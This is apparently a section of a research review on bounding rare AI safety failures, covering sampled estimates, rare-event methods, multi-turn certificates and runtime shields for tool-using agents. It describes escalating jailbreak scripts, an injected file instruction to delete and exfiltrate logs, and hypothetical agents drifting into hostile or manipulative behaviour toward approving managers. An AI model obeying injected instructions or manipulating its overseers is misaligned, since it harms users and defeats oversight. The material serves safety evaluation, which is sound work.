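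There is still some evidence that the earlier conversation matters. Models sometimes refused a harmful question on its own but answered it after other questions, even unrelated ones. In another test, on a single goal, longer sequences generally raised the limits for Llama, DeepSeek and Claude. However, longer sequences also give extra chances, and this test doesn't separate that effect from the effect of history.

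All four distributions represent people trying to extract dangerous information. Even the plain path draws from questions that a model wrote to serve a harmful goal. None resembles an emotional conversation or an ordinary one lasting dozens of turns. The adaptive user reacts only to whether the model refused, so it can't represent someone who becomes attached to the model or believes what it says. The judge checked for dangerous information, not for a change in the model's character.

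The statistical method would work for other users, though. Wang and colleagues allow a second language model to rewrite each question based on the conversation so far, as long as that model is part of the stated distribution. A tester could simulate a distressed user in the same way, although the simulated user may drift out of character.

### Estimating failures too rare to sample

If a failure occurs once in a million conversations, a tester uses almost all of their compute on conversations where nothing goes wrong. Several methods use samples more efficiently, but most give an estimate instead of a bound, and tests of these methods have so far used single prompts.

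Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested estimation methods on very small models with one, two or four layers. The methods estimated how often a model would choose a particular next token on inputs drawn from simple random distributions, such as strings of hexadecimal characters. The true rates were between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method had a budget of only 65,536 runs, and Wu and Hilton checked the estimates by running each model on about 4.3 billion inputs.

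One approach was importance sampling, which draws more of the inputs that are likely to cause the rare output and then corrects the estimate for the oversampling. Another was to extrapolate from the model's activations. One version splits each recorded activation into two uncorrelated parts and recombines parts from different inputs, which turns 65,536 recordings into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. This relies on the parts being independent. Both approaches beat ordinary sampling, and importance sampling did best. But importance sampling has to find inputs that cause the failure, while extrapolation could in principle work when nobody can find one. Neither approach gives an upper or lower bound, and both concern a single token of output.

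Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict the worst query in a large deployment from a much smaller test. They gave each query x an elicitation probability p(x), which is the chance that a response to it shows the bad behaviour, and converted it to a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p(x))

Among the riskiest queries, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls roughly in a straight line as the score rises. The researchers fitted that line to the ten highest scores in the test and extended it to larger numbers of queries. In tests on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, they used 900 queries to forecast the highest risk among 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 86% of the time.

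A developer can't treat such a forecast as an upper bound, because the forecast of the worst query's risk was too low 34% of the time across test sizes. The method also covers single queries, not trajectories. A developer could perhaps apply it to long conversations by treating each conversation history as a query and measuring the chance that the next response fails, but Jones and colleagues did not test that.

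#### Sampling from an unsafe copy

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimated the chance that a model gives a harmful response to one fixed prompt. They first sampled 10,000 responses to each of 313 harmful requests. Llama 3.1 8B complied with 1.6% of the requests when it always chose the most likely token, but with 74% of them at least once in 10,000 samples.

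To avoid taking so many samples, they steer the model's activations to create an unsafe copy that produces harmful responses more often. They sample k responses from the copy and correct for the difference:

estimate = (1/k) · Σ h(xᵢ) · P(xᵢ) / Q(xᵢ)

Here h(xᵢ) is 1 if the judge labels response xᵢ harmful and 0 otherwise, P(xᵢ) is the real model's probability of writing xᵢ, and Q(xᵢ) is the unsafe copy's probability of writing it. If a harmful response has a probability of 1 in 100 under the copy and 1 in 1,000,000 under the real model, each appearance counts as 1/10,000 of a failure.

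The unsafe copy has to stay reasonably close to the original model, or a few responses with very large weights will dominate the estimate. Angell and colleagues therefore mix the two models' token probabilities, or let the unsafe copy write only the opening of a response and the original model write the rest. They matched the estimates from 10,000 ordinary samples using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000.

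The estimate is unbiased, meaning it is correct on average over many repetitions, but it is not an upper or lower bound. If the unsafe copy rarely produces some kind of harm that the real model occasionally produces, most runs of the method will miss that harm and give an estimate that is too low.

The estimated probability of a harmful response can also change greatly with the wording of the prompt. For a request about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, the estimate for Microsoft's Phi-4 was just under one in a million. It rose to 19% for the most harmful of 25 rewordings, none of which was meant as an attack. A developer who certified the model on the original wording would know very little about how it responds to people who phrase the same request differently.

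Angell and colleagues propose an extension to conversations but do not test it. A simulated user would talk to the unsafe copy, and each conversation's weight would be the product of P/Q over the copy's responses. The simulated user's probabilities cancel because the user reacts to a given text in the same way whichever model wrote it.

The weights are likely to be a serious problem in long conversations. Suppose each response's weight averages 1 and its square averages 1.5, independently of the others. The squared weight of a 50-turn conversation then averages 1.5⁵⁰, or about 600 million, so even millions of sampled conversations could give a very unreliable estimate. If the tester steers only three of the responses, the average is about 3.4. But the tester would need to know which three responses matter, and gradual drift may not depend on any small set of responses.

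#### Adding up the harmful responses

Nazeri and colleagues' method gives a true lower bound on the probability of harm for one fixed prompt. It treats the possible responses as a tree in which every branch is a possible next token, and it searches the branches that look most likely to lead to harm. When it finds a harmful opening, it adds that opening's exact probability to a running total. Barring errors by the judge, the true probability of harm can't be lower than this total.

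One prompt asked Llama 3.2 3B for the best ways to rob a bank. At a temperature of 0.4, the search found harmful responses with a total probability of 1.34 in a million, which refuted a one-in-a-million limit for that prompt. With the same compute, ordinary sampling found no harmful responses and gave an interval from 0 to 10%.

The tree can't easily provide an upper bound, because any unexplored branch might be harmful. Nazeri and colleagues instead take their upper limits from Clopper–Pearson sampling, at a stated confidence. In the bank example, the true rate could be anywhere between about one in a million and one in ten. A tester could use a long conversation as the fixed prompt, but the result would still cover only the next response in that one conversation.

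### Searching an agent's likely runs

*Toward a Principled Framework for Agent Safety Measurement* (Lin, Suri and colleagues, 2026) extends this kind of search to whole agent runs. Its system, BOA, builds a tree that alternates between the agent's output and the results of its tool calls. BOA searches more closely the branches that seem likely to become unsafe and prunes those that are too improbable.

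A fixed probability cutoff would not work, because every additional token makes a trajectory less likely. If each token had a probability of 0.8, a 100-token trajectory would have a probability of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, and a 1,000-token trajectory about 10⁻⁹⁷. Lin and colleagues therefore set the cutoff relative to length:

τ(n) = ε · Lₙ

Lₙ is the average probability of the first n tokens over the agent's own runs of at least that length, and ε is a small fraction that the tester chooses. The safety score is the share of the probability above the cutoff that belongs to safe trajectories.

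On 72 tasks from a safety benchmark, the mean score was 0.53 for Qwen2.5 32B and 0.52 for Llama 3.1 70B. The researchers selected the tasks to include many on which models misbehave, so these scores do not measure failure rates in ordinary use. Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.88 on the tasks where all four tested models behaved safely when they always chose the most likely token, so a single run of the usual kind did not reveal some unsafe behaviour. The search took two to six minutes per task on average.

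The score does not bound the total risk, because the trajectories below the cutoff can hold most of the probability. Suppose that at every step one token has a probability of 0.9 and ten others have 0.01 each. The average probability Lₙ for 100 tokens is about 8 × 10⁻¹⁰, but a typical text has ten rare tokens and a probability of about 8 × 10⁻²⁵. With ε at one in a million, only texts with five or fewer rare tokens are above the cutoff. Together they hold about 6% of the probability, so an agent could have a perfect score while the other 94% remained unexamined.

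Real agents usually run with settings that remove unlikely tokens, so the cutoff may exclude less than this. BOA also has a time limit, so it often estimates the score from partial searches. Its most reliable output is an example of an unsafe run and that run's probability, which gives a lower bound on the probability of unsafe runs for that task.

### Testing a harmful task in stages

When a harmful outcome requires an agent to complete several steps, a tester can examine each step separately, which sometimes takes far fewer samples than testing the whole task. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, work out when this is valid and how many samples it saves.

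One method divides a task into k milestones that the agent must pass in order. The tester sets up the situation just before each milestone and lets the agent try from there. A "clean sheet" is a record in which the agent passes none of the milestones.

Suppose a harmful task has four milestones and the agent gets one try at each. A tester would need 3 million clean runs of the whole task to show that the agent completes it less than once in a million runs. A tester who tests each milestone separately only has to show that the four success probabilities multiply to less than one in a million. If they are equal, each must be below about 3.2%. The formula in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* requires 24 clean attempts at each milestone, or 96 in total, to show this. An agent with a 3.2% chance at every milestone would have less than a 5% chance of failing all 96 attempts. Unequal chances with the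 same product would be even easier to detect.

Agents can usually try again, and the savings then depend on what a failed attempt erases. Let p be the chance of passing each milestone and B the total number of attempts. For small p and large B, the probability of completing the task is roughly:

- B · pᵏ if every failed attempt sends the agent back to the start
- (B · p)ᵏ / k! if the agent keeps all its progress

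With four milestones, a pass rate of one in a thousand and 100 attempts, the first formula gives one in ten billion and the second gives about four in a million.

The same record of failures can therefore support very different claims. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues reanalysed a published test in which two Gemini 1.0 models failed all ten attempts at each of four milestones. They asked how many attempts the agent could make before its chance of completing the task might exceed 1%, at 97.5% confidence. The answer was at least 169 if every failed attempt erased all progress, but only 10 if the agent kept its progress.

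The difference grows with the number of attempts. To limit the risk to one in 10,000 over a million attempts, a tester needs about 1,200 clean responses if failures erase progress and about 16 million if they don't. A coding agent that saves its files is closer to the second case. So is a user gradually talking a model into a character, because the model's earlier concessions stay in the context.

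Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the chance of passing each milestone stays below its tested limit whatever happened earlier in the run. Persona drift could easily break this condition. Suppose one run in a thousand produces an agent with harmful aims, which then passes all four milestones, while the other agents pass none. Separate tests from fresh starts would give a pass rate of one in a thousand at each milestone. Multiplying these rates would put the risk at one in a trillion, when it is actually one in a thousand.

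Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues give a two-milestone version of this example. They also cite earlier work on systems that fail only if every component fails. That work found that testing the components separately is no better than testing the whole system when the failures can depend on one another in any way. Stages are thus most useful when the steps are separate obstacles, such as obtaining a password and then getting past a spending limit, and least useful when one change of character would get the agent through all of them.

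The prepared states also have to resemble those the agent would reach by itself. An agent that has reached the third milestone has a history of successful wrongdoing in its context, and a history prepared by a tester may influence the agent less. A test record with no failures doesn't show whether the two histories have the same effect.

### When the bound stops applying

Even a correct calculation covers only the system and the population that the tester sampled. Jones and colleagues likewise limit their forecasts to queries from the same distribution as the test. A simulated user can react to the model during a conversation, but real users also learn from one conversation to the next. Someone who restarts a conversation 1,000 times has about a 0.1% chance of seeing a one-in-a-million failure. People also share wordings that work, and results from Angell and colleagues suggest that rewording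 a request can raise its risk by several orders of magnitude. Covering users who deliberately search for failures requires a worst-case bound.

The mix of users can change without anyone trying to cause a failure. Suppose 1% of a service's conversations are emotional and these fail at a rate of 50 in a million, while the rest never fail. The overall rate is 0.5 in a million. If the emotional share rises to 5%, perhaps because the company starts advertising the product as a companion, the overall rate becomes 2.5 in a million with no change to the model. A developer who has bounded each group's failure rate separately can recalculate the total when the shares change. Establishing a bound of 50 in a million for the emotional group takes about 60,000 conversations from that group without a failure.

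A new model version needs a new test, because there is little reason to assume that a failure rate carries over from the old one. The drift gaps that Ding and colleagues measured, for example, changed greatly between Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5. A new system prompt, a different sampling temperature or, for agents, a different method of summarising old context also requires a new test. A developer who updates a model every month would need 3 million conversations without a failure each month to keep a one-in-a-million bound current.

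A bound from sampled trajectories also doesn't cover longer ones. If a test stops at turn 50 and 2% of real conversations continue past that point, the test alone can't rule out a failure in every one of those longer conversations. The upper bound on the failure rate across all conversations is then slightly above 2%, however many 50-turn conversations the tester ran. Assuming that the hazard stays constant after turn 50 would give a much lower bound, but the test provides no evidence for that assumption.

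A company can avoid some of these problems by running the judge on live conversations, which come from real users and have realistic lengths. Jones and colleagues suggest such monitoring to keep their forecasts up to date. On a popular service, 3 million conversations may accumulate quickly, and the company pays only for the judging. However, the resulting limit describes past traffic, and any failure the judge finds has already reached a user.

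## Worst-case certificates over many turns

A worst-case certificate holds even when a user searches for the one conversation that makes a model fail, as long as everything the user might do belongs to a set defined in advance. A limit estimated from sampled conversations does not cover such a user. Most worst-case certificates for language models apply to a single prompt, though researchers have recently tried to extend them to whole conversations. For agent runs, some researchers certify the software around the model and assume nothing about the model itself.

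### A conversation as a game against the user

*Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (Liu, Chong and colleagues, 2026) describes a conversation as a series of states. Each state is an embedding of the dialogue so far, and a safety rule classifies it as safe or unsafe. At every turn, an adversary who can see the current state picks a message, the model samples a response, and the two together determine the next state. The adversary's message can differ only slightly from a reference message, by at most five single-character edits in the main experiments.

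The k-turn robustness ρₖ is the chance that the first k states are all safe against the worst such adversary. The framework, called MTCR, looks for a number that ρₖ can't fall below. The simplest one uses p, the lowest chance of staying safe for one more turn across every safe state and every allowed message:

ρₖ ≥ pᵏ

If p is 0.95, this guarantees a 60% chance of staying safe for 10 turns, but only 8% for 50 turns. A developer who wanted to guarantee a 90% chance would have to end the conversation after two turns.

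This bound still holds under persona drift, because p already allows for the worst safe state, including any that a conversation reaches only after a long drift. However, the bound then applies the probability from that worst state to every turn. If a model stays safe on 99.99% of turns in ordinary contexts but on only 80% in a few drifted ones, p is 0.8 and the guaranteed probability of staying safe for 20 turns is about 1%.

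Liu and colleagues prove that no formula can give a better bound in general. Their example is a system in which every turn is safe with probability p, whatever came before, so the chance that all k turns are safe is exactly pᵏ. Proving a better bound requires knowing something more about how conversations behave.

### Dividing conversations into modes

MTCR's main idea is that conversations spend most of their time in a few regions of the state space, which Liu and colleagues call modes, and that moving between modes is riskier than staying in one. The framework estimates the lowest chance of staying safe within each mode and the lowest chance of moving safely between modes. It then multiplies these figures along the worst path the conversation could take.

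In the paper's example, a 20-turn conversation changes mode three times. Each of the other 17 turns is safe with probability at least 0.98, and each change with probability at least 0.7:

0.98¹⁷ · 0.7³ ≈ 0.243

With p at 0.9, the simple bound gives 0.9²⁰, or about 0.122, so modes double the guarantee.

The improvement depends on the conversation changing mode only three times. If the user could force a change at every turn, the guarantee would be 0.7²⁰, or about 0.08%. The example's numbers also conflict with the paper's appendix, which defines p over all allowed messages, including those that change the mode. Under that definition, p can't be 0.9 if the value for a mode change is 0.7. If both values were 0.9, the mode bound would be about 52%, so the example understates how much modes could help.

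To find the modes, Liu and colleagues embedded 500 safe conversations and clustered them into four groups. The theorem requires the modes to cover every safe state, but the researchers set each mode's radius to include only 90% of the safe states in its own cluster. They also acknowledge that modes built from safe conversations may not cover the states an attacker leads the model to. The modes may not cover the states reached through drift either. For example, a conversation in which the model has come to present itself as a conscious being may not resemble any of the 500.

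### Does safety persistence improve the bound?

MTCR also uses a property called safety persistence. The margin of a safe state is its distance from the nearest unsafe state. A system has (α, β)-persistence if, from every safe state and against every allowed adversary, the probability is at least β that the next state is safe and has a margin at least 1 − α times the current one. If α is 0.2, for example, the next state must keep at least 80% of the current margin.

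It follows that ρₖ ≥ βᵏ. Liu and colleagues say that this improves on pᵏ whenever β > p. In their example, p is 0.9 and β is 0.98, and the longest conversation that meets a 90% target increases from one turn under pᵏ to five under βᵏ.

The paper's own definitions seem to rule this out. The following check is not in the paper. Take any safe state and any allowed message, and let S be the event that the next state is safe. Let A be the event that the next state is safe and also keeps enough of its margin. A can't happen without S, so Pr(A) ≤ Pr(S). Persistence requires β to be no higher than Pr(A) for every safe state and allowed message, and p is the lowest value of Pr(S) over the same states and messages. Therefore:

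β ≤ lowest Pr(A) ≤ lowest Pr(S) = p

Persistence has to hold in every state, so if one state has only a 78% chance of staying safe, β can be at most 0.78. So βᵏ can equal pᵏ but not exceed it.

For LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, Liu and colleagues report a β of 0.79 and a p of 0.78. The gap of 0.01 could easily be sampling error, since they estimated β from 100 samples per mode, and an observed rate of 79 in 100 has a 95% interval from about 0.70 to 0.87. They also estimated β as an average over sampled states and messages, although it is defined as a minimum.

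A similar problem affects MTCR's final figures, which come from a formula that combines modes with persistence. The combined bound is the mode bound multiplied by β once for every change of mode. Since β is at most 1, the combined bound can't exceed the mode bound. Yet the paper reports a combined figure of 0.36 for LLaMA-2-7B-Chat at five turns, compared with 0.34 for modes alone and 0.31 for persistence alone. With the same estimates, the theorems support a figure of at most 0.34.

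The idea behind persistence may still work if conversations with a wide margin nearly always keep a wide margin. A developer could then certify only conversations that start with one, using the lowest chance of keeping it for another turn. This chance can be higher than p, because p also covers fragile states right next to the unsafe region.

### What the certified figures cover

Liu and colleagues tested six models with 150 harmful prompts and compared the certificates with the share of conversations that stayed safe under two attacks. One made random character edits. The other used a fixed script that moved from harmless questions to a harmful request, for example from home improvement to a tutorial on picking locks.

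| Model | Turns | Simple bound | MTCR certificate | Safe under random edits | Safe under escalating requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B-Chat | 5 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 66% | 55% |
| LLaMA-2-7B-Chat | 10 | 0.08 | 0.13 | 49% | 38% |
| LLaMA-2-7B-Chat | 20 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 30% | 22% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5 | 0.42 | 0.51 | 85% | 74% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 70% | 58% |
| GPT-4o | 5 | 0.44 | 0.55 | 88% | 78% |
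| GPT-4o | 10 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 73% | 62% |

These figures are for older models, so they are no guide to current ones. Even at face value, the GPT-4o certificate allows a failure in up to 68% of ten-turn conversations.

The observed shares are all higher than the certificates, and Liu and colleagues take this as confirmation that the bounds hold. But a certificate covers the worst possible adversary, and neither attack comes close to that. Random edits don't search for weaknesses, and the researchers describe their scripted attack as weaker than the adaptive attack it imitates.

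Some of the decline with length may also be due to the judge, which marks a response as unsafe if it contains a phrase such as "how to make" and no refusal. In the escalation test, every conversation of more than five turns included harmless filler before the harmful part. The longer context may have made the model less safe, but the judge could also have flagged harmless answers to the filler.

#### Small edits and ordinary drift

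The formal guarantee covers up to five character edits per message. That covers a few typos but not the deletion of the word "detailed" and the space after it, which takes nine edits, although the paper lists this deletion among its valid examples. The guarantee also weakens quickly as the adversary is allowed more edits. For LLaMA-2-7B-Chat at five turns, it falls from 0.49 with three edits to 0.24 with seven.

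Persona drift comes from what users say. In the experiments by Lu and colleagues, models moved away from the Assistant persona when users confided in them or pressed them about their inner lives. A few typos can't turn a request to sort a list into a confession of loneliness, so a certificate that covers misspellings of the request doesn't cover the confession. A developer could use the emotional conversation as the reference, but the certificate would then cover only that conversation and its misspellings. Liu and colleagues note that their framework would also work with a distance based on meaning, if someone found a way to certify a single turn under it.

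#### Worst cases from 100 samples

To estimate how safe a mode is, Liu and colleagues sampled 100 edited prompts and took the share that drew safe responses. The theorem needs the minimum over all allowed edits, but this share is an average. A 50-character message has more than 10¹⁶ variants with exactly five characters replaced. If one variant in a thousand always made the model fail, the true minimum would be zero, but 100 random samples would include none of those variants 90% of the time.

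The sample is also too small for a strict bound on the average. After 100 safe responses out of 100, the 95% lower limit on the chance of staying safe is about 97% per turn. Multiplied over 20 turns, that limit falls to 55%. To bound the chance of failure at one in a million over 20 turns would take about 60 million safe responses in every mode, and the bound would still not cover the worst edit.

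### Barriers inside the network

Activation capping guarantees that one internal number stays above a threshold, however long the conversation is. Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *BarrierSteer*, replace that fixed direction with a classifier that learns from examples which internal states go with unsafe responses. The classifier gives each state h a score b(h), which is positive if the state looks safe. As the model writes, the method makes the smallest change to the activations' movement u that satisfies:

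∇b(h) · u + α · b(h) ≥ 0

The first term is the rate at which the score changes, and α sets how fast the score may fall. A state far inside the safe region can move fairly freely, but one on the boundary can't move towards the unsafe side. Engineers use the same rule, called a control barrier function, to keep robots out of forbidden areas.

The method substantially reduced the success of ten attacks across four model families, but Tran and colleagues state that its guarantees depend on the classifier having learned the intended property. They trained the classifier on labels for whole responses, so even the harmless opening of an unsafe response counts as an unsafe state. The boundary it learned from these labels may be in the wrong place for an emotional conversation at turn 80.

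Barrier methods give firmer guarantees when the system's dynamics are known. For example, *PAC Finite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Disturbance Distributions* (Wu, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) uses sampled disturbances to certify safety over a fixed number of steps. The method needs an exact rule for how the state responds to each disturbance, and nobody has such a rule for a conversation.

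### Certifying the tools instead of the model

The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) found only one study of probabilistic safety for agents among the papers it collected, *ProbGuard* (2025). ProbGuard learns a Markov chain from records of an agent's runs and raises an alert when the estimated chance of remaining safe falls too low. Because the chain describes how that agent tends to behave, a change in the agent's character could make the chain's predictions wrong.

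Baheri and Wei (2026) avoid this in *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* by assuming nothing about what the agent will choose to do. They place a filter, called a shield, between the agent and its tools. An engineer picks a few yes-or-no questions, such as whether the agent can write to files and whether it is inside a protected folder, and the answers form the state. For each state, the shield lists the permitted actions, which always include halting and handing over to a person.

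The certificate limits the chance of reaching an unsafe state within T actions. Let Vₖ(s) be the highest possible chance of reaching an unsafe state from s within k more actions. V₀(s) is 1 if s is already unsafe and 0 otherwise. For any other state in which the agent is still running:

Vₖ(s) = the maximum, over permitted actions a, of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · Vₖ₋₁(s′)

Here P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′, and the sum runs over all possible next states. The calculation works backwards from the end of the run. At each state it assumes that the agent takes the most dangerous permitted action.

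Suppose an agent without write access can request it, and each request succeeds half the time. Once it has access, each write has a 2% chance of causing irreversible harm.

| Actions left | Highest risk without write access | Highest risk with write access |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 2% |
| 2 | 1% | 3.96% |
| 3 | 2.48% | 5.88% |

For example, the 2.48% is half of 3.96% (the request succeeds) plus half of 1% (it fails). If the shield forbids writing, every figure in the table becomes zero.

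This calculation doesn't depend on the agent's character. The bound holds for any agent whose executed actions stay on the permitted list, even if its choices depend on the entire transcript. It therefore covers an agent that has become hostile after 5,000 steps, inherited another agent's bad history, or lost its instructions in a summary. A deployer can also replace the model without recomputing the certificate.

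#### Estimating the probabilities

The probabilities P are unknown, so Baheri and Wei estimate them from logs of earlier runs. Around each estimate they build a set of distributions that the data can't rule out, and the calculation uses the most dangerous distribution in the set. For each state and action, the set includes every distribution over the possible outcomes whose total difference from the estimate is at most:

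√( (2/n) · ln( (2ᵐ − 2) · R / δ ) )

Here n is the number of observations, m is the number of possible outcomes, R is the number of state-action pairs and δ is the chance that the logs are unrepresentative. The engineer fixes n for each pair before looking at the logs. If a pair has too few observations, the calculation allows any distribution over its possible outcomes. It therefore treats an untried action that could cause harm as certain to cause it.

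This margin shrinks slowly as observations accumulate. With 4,000 observations of an action in a given state, three outcomes, 100 state-action pairs and δ at 0.05, the calculation can move up to about 3.4 percentage points of probability to that action's worst outcome. Reducing that to one in a million would take nearly 5 trillion observations of the same action in the same state. In practice, a one-in-a-million certificate therefore requires permitting only actions for which no listed outcome can lead to harm.

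#### Results

Baheri and Wei first tested the method on a small grid where they could calculate the true risk. The method used 12,000 logged runs to build a shield and certify that at most 7.2% of runs would reach the unsafe area within 16 moves. The true worst-case risk was 0.9%. They repeated this with 100 new sets of logs, and the true risk was below the certified limit every time.

They then tested a simulated file system, using logs from a well-behaved agent. A shield that treated the estimated probabilities as exact certified zero risk because the logs contained no harm, but an adversarial agent then caused harm in every trial. The robust shield also certified zero risk, to two decimal places, and the adversary caused no harm under it. This shield forbade only 4.2% of the state-action pairs.

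In the last test, seven agents used that shield without refitting. Six were language models from the Qwen2.5 family, with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. In 39 of each agent's 150 runs, a file contained a hidden instruction to delete the production logs and email them out. Without the shield, the agents' unsafe rates ranged from zero to 84.7%. With it, none of the 1,050 runs ended unsafely. That result alone would only show, at 95% confidence, that the average failure rate is below 0.29%, so most of the assurance comes from the calculation.

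Agents could still complete tasks with the shield in place. One 3-billion-parameter model completed its task more often with the shield (38.7% of runs, up from 3.3%), because a blocked action prompted it to get the confirmation it had skipped.

#### The assumptions

The certificate depends on four assumptions about the environment:

- The current state and action determine the probabilities of the next state, and earlier history adds nothing.
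- Unsafe states are permanent.
- Halting is always possible and safe.
- The environment responds to an action in the same way whichever agent takes it.

The engineer must also list every possible outcome of each action, because a missing outcome breaks the guarantee.

Baheri and Wei calculate that if earlier history can change the probabilities for a given state and action by a total of η, the limit over T actions rises by at most Tη/2. In their main test on the file system, they compared cases where an agent took the same action in the same state but had arrived from different states. The largest difference was 0.084, which was no more than chance would produce. A true η of that size could raise the limit for ten actions by up to 42 percentage points. The increase would be zero if no permitted action had a harmful outcome on its list, which is presumably why the shield could certify zero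 risk. Their test can show that the chosen facts are inadequate, as it did when they removed the fact that recorded confirmation, but it can't show that the facts are sufficient.

### When the environment includes people

A file system responds to a delete command in the same way whatever the agent's character, but a person's response can depend on it. Suppose an agent needs a manager's approval before it can make a payment, and in the logs, managers approved half of such requests. An agent that has become manipulative might get approval far more often, so persona drift could invalidate a certificate that relies on the logged rate. An engineer could instead assume that managers always approve, but the certificate would then hold only if the payment itself were safe.

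An agent's speech is even harder to certify, because the shield has to detect the forbidden act. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) compares rules for an assistant that handles email and payments. Software can check exactly whether transfers to one recipient exceed a daily limit. But a rule against emailing personal data to unapproved recipients needs a judge to decide what counts as personal data, and the judge will make mistakes. A rule against speaking as a mass murderer also needs a fallible judge.

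Ray shows how to calibrate such a judge on known violations to keep the share it misses below a chosen limit. The limit holds only if the violations in deployment resemble those in the calibration set, and Ray warns that blocking an action can change what the agent proposes next. With too few examples, the only rule that meets the limit may be to block everything. Under the standard calibration method, a limit of 1% requires at least 99 known violations, and a limit of one in a million requires at least 999,999.

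A runtime certificate can therefore limit what a drifted agent does to files, accounts and machines. A companion chatbot's only action is to reply, so a certificate adds almost no protection beyond what the judge's accuracy provides.

### When an assumption fails partway through a run

Zhong and Zhu provide a way to account for assumptions that usually hold but sometimes fail. Suppose a certificate guarantees that a system stays in its safe region as long as every assumption holds. Let εₜ be an upper limit on the probability that any assumption fails at step t, whatever happened before. Then over H steps:

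Pr(the system leaves the safe region) ≤ ε₀ + ε₁ + … + ε_H−1

By the union bound, the chance that an assumption fails during a run is at most the sum of the chances at each step. If that chance is one in 100,000 per step, the bound reaches 1 at 100,000 steps, so the certificate guarantees nothing for runs of that length or longer.

Zhong and Zhu's guarantee assumes, among other things, that the model keeps to a fixed list of proposals that their harness prepares for. In their experiment, the model kept to the list in 428 of 450 episodes, and the full harness had no violations in those 428. The guarantee did not cover the other 22 episodes (4.9%). Zhong and Zhu caution against using a frequency from one experiment as εₜ, which needs separate justification.

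Persona drift could make εₜ rise during a run if a drifted model is more likely to propose something that isn't on the list. A developer would then need evidence from late in long runs to bound εₜ. Baheri and Wei's shield doesn't have this weakness, because it blocks any action it doesn't explicitly permit, but it still depends on the engineer's list of outcomes. If the engineer forgot that a backup script also deletes files, every run would have that gap. Zhong and Zhu class such an omission as an error in the specification, and no εₜ accounts for it.
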